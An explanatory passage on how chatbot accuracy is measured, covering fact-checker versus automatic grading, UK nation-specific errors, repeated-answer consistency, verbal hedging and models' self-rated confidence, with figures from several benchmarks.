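Some of the more serious faults wouldn't show up as inconsistency. Chatbots presented outdated policies and figures as current, and gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. Prescriptions, for example, are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but many adults in England pay for them. A chatbot that told everyone in the UK to expect a charge would be wrong for millions of people, even if it gave the same answer every day for ten weeks. Such answers also sound confident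 because they leave out the date or condition that would have warned the reader.

Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions an earlier trial in 2026 in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. Full Fact had also written about an earlier case in which the chatbot Grok mistook video of a fire in Glasgow for an incident in Tel Aviv. Claims that need a fact-checker are probably harder than questions about public services, so the benchmark's milder results don't show that chatbots have improved.

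### Fact-checkers and automatic graders

A fact-checker can notice that an answer is true in England but misleading in Wales, while an automatic grader will usually catch this only if the reference answer includes the distinction. Full Fact also publishes its questions, benchmark answers and analysis, so others can see the reasons for its judgements and more easily dispute them in a useful way.

This care limits the sample to 22 questions. A chatbot that handled 5% of such questions badly would still have a 32% chance of handling 22 random ones well. For CitizenQuery-UK, the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British organisation, instead generated more than 22,000 pairs of questions and answers from the government's website and used them to test 11 models. ODI found that the quality of every model's answers varied widely, with a "long tail" that it took as a sign of unreliability. A set this large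 can reveal rare failures that 22 questions would miss, but people can't check every reference answer or grade by hand.

Grading mistakes are a particular problem when measuring consistency. Suppose a grader misjudges 12% of answers at random, about as often as HalluHard's grader disagreed with people. A chatbot that gave a correct answer in slightly different words every day for 70 days would appear to be wrong on about eight of them, and readers would attribute the grader's inconsistency to the chatbot.

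Humanity's First Exam reduces this risk by using short answers and clear rules. Its grader is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 audit the answers Gemini marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. This suggests that the grader rarely rejects correct answers, but because the audit covered only failed responses, it doesn't measure how many wrong answers the grader accepted.

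Human and automatic results are also hard to compare when they use different definitions of a bad answer. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a 90% chance that a leading chatbot's response about the US midterm elections will have a material flaw. These flaws include factual errors, partisan slant and citations to foreign state-controlled media, so this figure and Full Fact's more favourable findings could both be right. For a benchmark that runs every day, it would make sense for fact-checkers to write the reference answers, including the necessary conditions, and recheck a sample of the automatic grades.

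### What repetition reveals about guessing

When a model hasn't learned a fact, its answers often vary. If it chose a birthday at random from 365 dates, two guesses would match once in 365 times. Wei and colleagues found that answers repeated more often were more likely to be right, which fits this pattern. The consistency check in the *Nature* study, which determines when to abstain, is based on the same pattern.

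Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is true. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, a model has memorised the correct answer to 700 and a false answer to 50, and that it guesses differently each time on the other 250. A user who asks each question five times and keeps only the answers that never change will discard all the guesses. Of the remaining 750 answers, 93% are correct, up from 70%. But asking more times would not remove the 50 false answers, because the model gives them every time. Models can repeat common misconceptions and outdated facts in this way, as well as the false statements that Atmakuru and Goyal found them memorising from their own training.

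The results of Humanity's First Exam show how the problem can grow as models get better. This table, calculated from the published scores, gives the chance of each outcome when a model answers the same prompt four times, averaged over all 544 prompts.

| Model | All four right | Some right, some wrong | All four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 93.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
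| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.9% | 24.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% |

For Flash-Lite, a mixture of right and wrong answers was almost twice as common as four wrong ones. Astra made far fewer mistakes, but when it got a question wrong once, it usually got it wrong every time. An Astra user who repeated a question after a wrong answer would therefore rarely get a right one. The user might still become suspicious if the wrong answers differed from each other, but these figures don't show whether they did. Most of the failures involve images rather than memorised facts, so the pattern may not hold for questions about history or law.

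### Confidence expressed in words

A user who asks only once has to rely on the answer's wording for signs of doubt. In Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Labelling by a second language model gave lower rates (26%, 10% and 6%) but the same order. Most wrong answers from each company's models therefore gave the reader no verbal warning.

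Hedging helps readers spot errors only if it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones, and the researchers checked for it only in wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and hedges on 40% of the wrong ones. If it also hedges on 40% of the right ones, hedged and unhedged answers are equally likely to be wrong, at 5%. If it hedges on only 5% of the right ones, about 30% of hedged answers are wrong, compared with about 3% of unhedged ones. Anthropic's models hedged on 39% of their wrong answers, which could fit either case.

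There is better evidence from asking models directly how confident they are. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 38 tasks, including mathematics, coding, science and questions with no known answer. After each response, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things, such as the effort the task had required and its own ability to do it. The models persistently rated their confidence too high, even the larger ones.

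Ratings of effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings of confidence did. On the AUC-ROC scale, where 50% is chance, the best rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points. Choosing the best of several ratings after seeing the results somewhat inflates that gap. But effort was most often the best rating, and it was also less overoptimistic. Bhattacharyya and colleagues claim only that the effort rating helps to predict failure, not that a model senses effort as a person does.

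Effort ratings had the clearest advantage on tasks that require reasoning, while ability and confidence ratings were more useful on tasks that depend mainly on recall. A model's stated confidence can therefore help a user decide which factual answers to check first, but "9 out of 10" doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right.
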